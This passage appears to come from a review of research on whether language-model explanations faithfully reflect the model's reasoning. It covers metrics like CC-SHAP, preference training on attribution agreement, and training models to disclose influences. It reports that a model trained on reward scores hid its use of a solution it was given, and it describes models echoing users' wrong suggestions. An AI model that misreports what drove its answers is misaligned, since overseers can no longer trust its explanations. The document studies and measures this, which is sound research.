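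Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases. In a separate experiment with a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it scored 0.936 on object counting, which suggests that a metric can distinguish between those explanations. Zaman and Srivastava left CC-SHAP out of that experiment because it was too slow, so its diagnosticity on larger models is unknown.

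### Why yes-or-no metrics score near zero

CC-SHAP seems to do much better than the other post-hoc metrics, but mainly because of how the benchmark treats ties. The faithful explanation must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Ties are also very likely for the other two metrics because of the benchmark's design. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a simulator will usually predict that answer from either one. In counterfactual edits, neither prewritten explanation is likely to contain a randomly chosen adjective, so both usually get the same verdict.

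Chance is not 0.5 for metrics that often give both explanations the same score, because diagnosticity gives no credit for ties. Suppose a metric passes or fails each explanation at random, with equal probability. It will pass the faithful explanation and fail the unfaithful one in a quarter of pairs on average, so its diagnosticity is 0.25. Suppose another metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 3% of pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 1%, and both equally in the remaining 96%. Its diagnosticity is 0.03, although it is correct in three quarters of the pairs that aren't ties. If ties earned half a point, it would score 0.51.

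Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the corruption tests on Qwen. On fact checking, early answering scored 0.030 with verdicts and 0.752 with probabilities, while paraphrasing scored 0.278 with verdicts and 0.561 with probabilities. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. They may be, since probabilities contain more information, but much of the gap would appear even if the probabilities only broke ties at random.

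*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduces a test of whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words have a larger effect on the model's predictions. They did, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 models and also found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on all its metrics. These tests only check which words an explanation contains, so an illogical explanation can score well if it mentions the right ones.

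### Did the edits work?

The benchmark's labels are correct only if the edits changed the model's reasons. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should usually have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all of the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradicted widely known facts.

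If the labels for the analogy task really were wrong more than half the time, Gemma's 0.898 would be a bad result. CC-SHAP would have matched the labels in about 90% of pairs, so it could have identified the truly faithful explanation in at most about 60%. But perplexity is unreliable here too. "The capital of France is Paris" is so common that a model may assign it a higher probability even after a successful edit.

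A low perplexity doesn't show that the model used the new fact to reach its answer. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation largely repeats a sentence from the prompt, which would make it probable whether or not the model used the fact. Choosing the more probable explanation would give a diagnosticity close to 1 on fact checking, well above that of any of the metrics, but this rule would be of little use on ordinary explanations, which are probable because the model generated them.

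Fact checking also has the advantage that the edit changes the correct answer from "Yes" to "No", so a model that answers "No" has at least responded to the edit. In the other three tasks the correct answer stays the same, so a model unaffected by the edit could still get it right.

Most of the results also use explanations that came from templates or GPT-4o rather than from the model itself, so that each would clearly state the planted reason. When Qwen generated its own explanations, CC-SHAP's post-hoc scores were 0.547 for fact checking, 0.233 for analogy, 0.414 for object counting and 0.575 for multi-hop reasoning. These scores are no better overall, but Qwen's explanations for the analogy and counting tasks often failed to mention the edited facts.

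Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes facts in the model's weights. CC-SHAP's post-hoc scores were 0.541 for fact checking, 0.130 for analogy and 0.580 for object counting. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the scores under the two editing methods and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. However, each correlation covers only eight pairs of scores, and the scores for simulatability and counterfactual edits are close to zero under both methods. Without those two, the correlation is still 0.89 for analogy, but only 0.15 for object counting and −0.37 for fact checking.

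### Does CC-SHAP agree with other tests?

A weaker way to validate a metric is to check whether it agrees with others. CC-SHAP agrees most often with the counterfactual edits test, although the correlation is weak. In Parcalabescu and Frank's results, the correlation was at least 0.10 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and −0.10 or lower in five. With 100 questions per combination, chance alone would produce about nine combinations in each group, so there seems to be a positive relationship.

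Adding mistakes had the second-highest number of positive correlations with CC-SHAP, but also the highest number of negative ones. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that the quality of the edits varies and that the models don't always understand them. In Yeo and colleagues' results for six Gemma 2 models on three tasks, average CC-SHAP scores correlate at about 0.28 with pass rates on counterfactual edits. With only 18 pairs of averages, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

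Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because nobody has established that the other tests measure faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several corruption tests with labels for individual chains of thought, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a set of logic questions, kappa across four models ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for adding mistakes and from −0.15 to 0.13 for early answering. The labels for these unedited models are themselves judgements, so the low agreement doesn't prove the tests wrong, but it makes the tests a poor standard for validating CC-SHAP.

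Tests that alter an explanation may also measure how readily a model follows the text it is given. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the model its own explanation as supporting text, has the model rewrite the explanation to favour another answer, and counts the original as faithful if the answer then changes. A model that follows any text it is given would pass, regardless of how it reached its first answer.

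Some newer metrics test faithfulness by changing the knowledge stored in a model instead of its prompt or reasoning text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) cites later work by Zaman and Srivastava in which these metrics and the text-based ones could lead to different conclusions about the same reasoning.

### Gradients and admitted hints

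Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, validated some related measures by checking whether a model's reasoning admits to using a hint. Their gradient measures don't compare an answer with an explanation. They attribute only the answer, and measure how much it depends on the chain of thought and how much directly on the prompt. With $g_t$ as the size of the gradient for token $t$, the share for the chain of thought is

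$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{reasoning}} g_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt, reasoning, answer}} g_t}$$

A high share suggests that the model used its reasoning. Jia and colleagues calculate a similar share for the prompt, where a high value suggests a shortcut from the question to the answer. They also measure how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when given only the reasoning.

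Qwen3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered difficult science questions that came with a hint, and the analysis kept the questions on which the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. Qwen also scored as more faithful on both gradient measures and the uncertainty measure.

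Another measure ranked the models in the wrong order. It records how much the answer's probabilities change when the model can no longer attend to its reasoning. This change should be larger for Qwen, the more faithful model, but it was smaller. The difference was statistically significant despite being in the wrong direction, so significance here shows that a measure distinguishes the two models but doesn't show that it does so because of their faithfulness.

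With two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of putting them in the right order. The two gradient measures are also shares of the same total, so their results aren't independent. Since the shares are sums over tokens, longer reasoning could raise the chain of thought's share whether or not the model used it more. A better test would compare cases within one model to see whether that share is higher when the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

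### Predicting behaviour from attributions

If attribution scores show what a model relies on, they should help an observer predict its behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

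Some explanations were attribution scores turned into words, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence. Hong and Roth obtained the scores with MExGen, a method that changes parts of the input and records the effect on the output. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the percentage of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
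|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the most important sentence helped much more than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Naming the most important word hardly helped, which is a concern for agreement scores because they compare importance token by token. But the judge saw only one highlighted word at a time, while an agreement score uses the whole attribution vector. The second question was also a random one about the same passage, and the word that mattered for one question may be irrelevant to another.

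Much of the gain from chains of thought came from information about the passage rather than about the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Sentences may have helped similarly, by pointing the judge to a useful part of the passage. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the original, adding explanations to the training material. Chains of thought consistently helped there too, but the gains from attributions mostly did not carry over.

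## Can models be trained to raise agreement, and does faithfulness follow?

Training can raise agreement scores, but the gains in language models are small and mostly don't carry over from one attribution method to another. The main experiment did not test whether the explanations became more faithful. Other researchers have used attribution or input removal to train or revise explanations, and some tested the results more convincingly.

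### An early version with images

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, trained an explanation generator on agreement years before the work on large language models. One module of their system answers a question about a photograph, and another explains the answer. They froze the answering module, so training could change only the explanations.

For each human-written explanation in the training data, they used Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images, to score the objects in the photograph twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. In a surfing photograph, for example, the answer depended mostly on the surfer, so they rejected an explanation that depended mostly on the waves. They discarded every explanation whose scores had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the answer's scores, and also removed questions the system got wrong,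 which left about 15,000 of 29,000 explanations. In a further version, they added one minus the cosine similarity to the training loss.

| Training data | Grad-CAM agreement | Match with LIME's top two objects |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 random explanations | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 15,000 filtered explanations | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Filtered, with agreement in the loss | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The rise in Grad-CAM agreement is unsurprising, since Wu and Mooney trained on that score. The LIME result is better evidence because it comes from a second attribution method. LIME is used to find the objects that influenced the answer, which are then compared with the objects the explanation refers to. However, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that the agreement score covers only the image. If the answer depended mainly on the wording of the question, the score would miss that.

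### Preference training on agreement scores

Admoni and colleagues seem to be the first to try optimising this kind of agreement directly in large language models. They write that no earlier method optimised it directly, but that overlooks Wu and Mooney.

1. They rank the five explanations sampled for each answer by their Spearman correlation with the answer.
2. They keep the highest-ranked explanation, $z^+$, and the lowest-ranked, $z^-$.
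3. They train the model to prefer $z^+$ to $z^-$ with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO needs only pairs of texts and a record of which one is better. With $x$ as the question, $y$ as the answer, $\pi$ as the model in training and $\pi_0$ as the original model, the standard loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid x,y)}{\pi_0(z^+\mid x,y)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid x,y)}{\pi_0(z^-\mid x,y)}\right]\right)$$

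where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the better explanation more probable relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model has to move. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Admoni and colleagues set $\beta$ to about 5 for the 8B model on ECQA, so by the time the better explanation has become twice as probable relative to the worse one, the loss is already down to 0.03 and there is little left to learn from that pair. For a text of several dozen words, that is a small change.

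The attribution scores determine only which explanation in each pair counts as better. Training computes no new attributions, so the model learns to write certain explanations but doesn't directly learn to use the question differently.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA with LIME. Spearman correlations here and in the rest of this section are multiplied by 100. For comparison, Admoni and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the best explanations without showing it the worst ones.

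| Model | Accuracy | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 5.0 | 18.2 | 31.3 |
| After preference training | 69.7% | 7.9 | 20.6 | 33.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 71.5% | −3.5 | 10.7 | 24.5 |

Preference training raised all three scores by two to three points. Admoni and colleagues emphasise the 57% rise in the score for the worst explanations, which is large mainly because that score started low. On ARC-Easy they describe a change from −1.9 to 1.8 as nearly a doubling, but a percentage change from a negative number has no clear meaning.

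If the best of the five explanations really agreed with the answer much better than the others, a model that learned to write such explanations should move towards the best-of-five score. The mean rose by 2.4 points, while the gap to that score was 13. The high value of $\beta$ may have limited the gain. Noise may have limited it too, since the gap between the best and worst explanations with LIME is about as wide as chance would produce. Many of the preferences would then be arbitrary, and the model could learn little from them.

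Oddly, supervised fine-tuning lowered the mean score by 7.5 points, even though the training texts were the model's own explanations, chosen for their high scores. Admoni and colleagues conclude that training has to contrast good explanations with bad ones. That may be right, but the drop also shows that fine-tuning can unintentionally change agreement by about three times the 2.4 points gained from preference training. Training a model on the same pairs with randomly assigned preferences would show how much of that gain comes from the agreement scores, but Admoni and colleagues don't report such a control.

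They also trained Qwen2.5 7B on ECQA and say that the trends hold. The worst-of-five score rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. The main text mentions only the two rises, and the fall appears only in an appendix. For the Llama models on the same dataset, the published margins of error are around 0.3, so a rise of 0.04 is not evidence of an effect.

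### Did the answers change instead?

Preference training covers only the explanations, but the same network produces the answers, so the answers' attribution vectors can change too. A higher agreement score could mean that the explanations now depend on the words the original answers depended on. It could also mean that the answers now depend on different words, or that LIME now scores the words differently.

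Admoni and colleagues offer a way to distinguish these possibilities. In one condition, the original model answers and the trained model explains the answer. In another, the trained model does both. The table shows the mean Spearman correlations.

| Dataset and method | Model | Original model does both | Trained model only explains | Trained model does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, LIME | 8B | 18.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
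| ECQA, LIME | 3B | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| ECQA, integrated gradients | 8B | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| ECQA, integrated gradients | 3B | 36.7 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | 8B | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | 3B | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| ARC-Easy, integrated gradients | 8B | 45.6 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| ARC-Easy, integrated gradients | 3B | 43.2 | 44.0 | 46.2 |

For the 8B model with LIME, nearly all of the gain remains when the original model gives the answers, so the explanations changed in the intended direction. In five of the eight rows, including all four for the 3B model, most of the gain disappears, so those gains required a change in the answers or their attributions.

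Admoni and colleagues see the higher scores in the last column as a sign that one trained model aligns its answers with its explanations. That might be enough for a developer who can replace the original model. But if the aim is to explain the answers of a model already in use, only the middle column matters, where the gains are between 0.1 and 3 points.

### Gains that stay with one attribution method

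Training on ECQA could also raise agreement on other datasets. When the trained 8B model gave both the answers and the explanations, its mean Spearman correlation with LIME rose from 19.5 to 21.6 on CODAH and from 11.8 to 13.5 on ARC-Challenge. With the original model's answers, however, the CODAH score fell to 18.3. The trained model's accuracy on CODAH also dropped, from 81.3% to 77.7%. This drop could be partly chance, since the test set has only about 280 questions, but it exceeds the 1.5% limit that Admoni and colleagues give for the datasets they trained on.

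The gains did not transfer between attribution methods. In the published comparison, models were trained on integrated-gradients preferences and scored with LIME. Across two models, two training sets and two test sets, changes in the mean Spearman correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.4, with margins of about 0.5.

Admoni and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the methods define importance. They reject the alternative explanation that training exploited a quirk of one method. They trained only on Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, and they argue that exploiting such a quirk would have made it worse.

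A rise in both the Spearman correlation and the cosine doesn't show that explanations have become more faithful, because both measures are computed from the same attribution vectors. Suppose LIME's padding tokens disrupt the model and make the first few words of a question seem important for almost any output. Explanations that are more sensitive to this disruption will then agree better with the answer, so preference training will favour them. Both measures will rise with LIME, but integrated gradients, which disturbs the input differently, may show no gain.

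The cosine gains are also weak evidence. The largest, 92.8%, is a rise from about 0.011 to 0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. With LIME, most of the gain in mean cosine disappears when the original model gives the answers and the trained model only explains them. On ECQA, for instance, the 8B model's mean cosine rose from 0.081 to 0.097 when the trained model did both, but stayed at 0.081 when it only explained.

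The transfer could have failed because training exploited a quirk, or because LIME and integrated gradients measure two real but different kinds of importance. Testing the trained model without attribution scores could help decide between these explanations, for example with the word-insertion test or a benchmark with planted reasons like the one for diagnosticity. Admoni and colleagues instead checked that the explanations still read well. Three annotators rated 80 of them, and plausibility averaged 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. These ratings suggest that training did little harm to plausibility, but they do not measure faithfulness.

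Gains can transfer between different kinds of faithfulness metrics. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* trained models on metrics that alter the text, then measured faithfulness by altering the model's stored knowledge. Scores on this second measure rose in 40 of 48 cases, though the size of the gains varied a lot. These metrics apply to chains of thought, not to post-hoc explanations, but a similar result for agreement would make it much more convincing that training for agreement improves faithfulness.

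### Training on influential words

Attribution can also supply the explanations used for training. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and recorded how much the probability of the model's prediction fell. They used the word with the largest drop as the target explanation for that text. For example, if redacting "hate" in "I hate waking up early" lowered the probability of "negative" the most, they trained the model to name "hate" as the most important word.

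The study trained two models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An explanation passed if redacting the word it named changed the model's prediction. On tweets, the pass rate rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. It also rose on three of the other four combinations of task and model, but fell from 25% to 20% for the smaller model on news topics. Training on the correct labels instead of the explanations brought little or no improvement.

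In many texts no single word decides the prediction, which limits how high these pass rates can go. Even the constructed explanations passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model on a sample of the tweets, so the trained model came close to what was possible.

Redaction both produced the training examples and tested the results, so the measure of success was not independent. This is less of a problem than with agreement scores, because redaction tests what the explanation claims. If "hate" was the most important word, removing it should affect the prediction. Doi and colleagues also found that models trained on one style of explanation improved on others. A model trained to name important words became better at rewriting a text to reverse its own prediction. This evidence is somewhat more independent, because the rewritten texts contain new words that never received a score during training.

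Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use attribution without training. The model answers and explains as usual. It then receives a list of the five input words most important for its answer and rewrites its explanation, up to three times. Wang and Atanasova ran the word-insertion test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average failure rates over three datasets.

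| Feedback | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's own written critique | 47.6% |
| Five words that the model itself chose | 37.2% |
| Five words from integrated gradients | 36.3% |
| Five words from the model's attention weights | 36.0% |

The test is far from independent of the method. The model is prompted to include the five words in its explanation, and the test then checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. An explanation can pass because that word was among the five, regardless of what it says about it.

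A random list of words would also help. The altered lobster question contains the statements "Lobsters live in the ocean" and "Lobsters live in the centrifugal mountains". These have only seven different words between them, so five chosen at random would include "centrifugal" 71% of the time. Questions in the other two datasets are usually longer, so a random list is less likely to include the right words. But without a random list for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding the right words and how much from mentioning more of the question. Attribution also improved on the models' own choice of words by only about one point.

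### Training models to report what changed their answers

Ordinary preference training can make explanations less faithful. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) put the solution in the prompt but discouraged the model from using it. The reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge, gave higher average scores to responses in which the model did not admit to using the solution. Training on these scores widened the gap between what the model used and what it acknowledged in its reasoning. The paper proposes causal attribution as a remedy.

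Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward disclosure directly. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the answer changes. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, so it can't maximize its reward by mentioning every insertion.

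The measure of success was the correlation, across a dataset, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, training raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66 on new questions, and to 0.69 on a dataset absent from training. Because the measure is nearly the same as the reward, testing on a different type of insertion is more demanding. Llama showed some transfer from random words to user opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none in either.

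In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but they still didn't mention the insertions when they explained their answers. Recognising an influence and stating it in an explanation seem to need separate training.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to end each answer by stating which source they relied on, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or the output of a search tool. Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model answers "Sydney" at most once, and as not influential if it does so three or four times. If it does so twice, they drop the example.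 Otherwise, they correct the final statement to match this finding, leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the result.

The measure of success was balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model credits sources that mattered and how often it omits those that didn't matter. Guessing scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3 8B's score for user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on shuffled statements left it at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

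But a crude rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion does almost as well. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggestion as their answer unless it influenced them. Qwen3 8B's improvement from 0.49 to 0.77 on answers that match the suggestion is more informative, because the rule is no better than guessing on those answers.

The same removal rule generated the training statements and scored the results, but on different questions. It checks the model's claim against its behaviour and doesn't use attribution scores, so a quirk of LIME or integrated gradients couldn't have produced the gain. Zhou and colleagues also tested sources absent from training. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed expertise, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the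 system prompt. On misleading passages written by other researchers, it rose from 0.66 to at least 0.77. This is the strongest independent evidence from any of these training methods, although it concerns which source a model used, not how it reasoned from that source.

The transfer depended on variety in the training data. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting tool outputs (its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53) because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Even the model trained on all four types of source often contradicted itself. When its reasoning included a draft statement of what it had relied on, the final statement disagreed with the draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.
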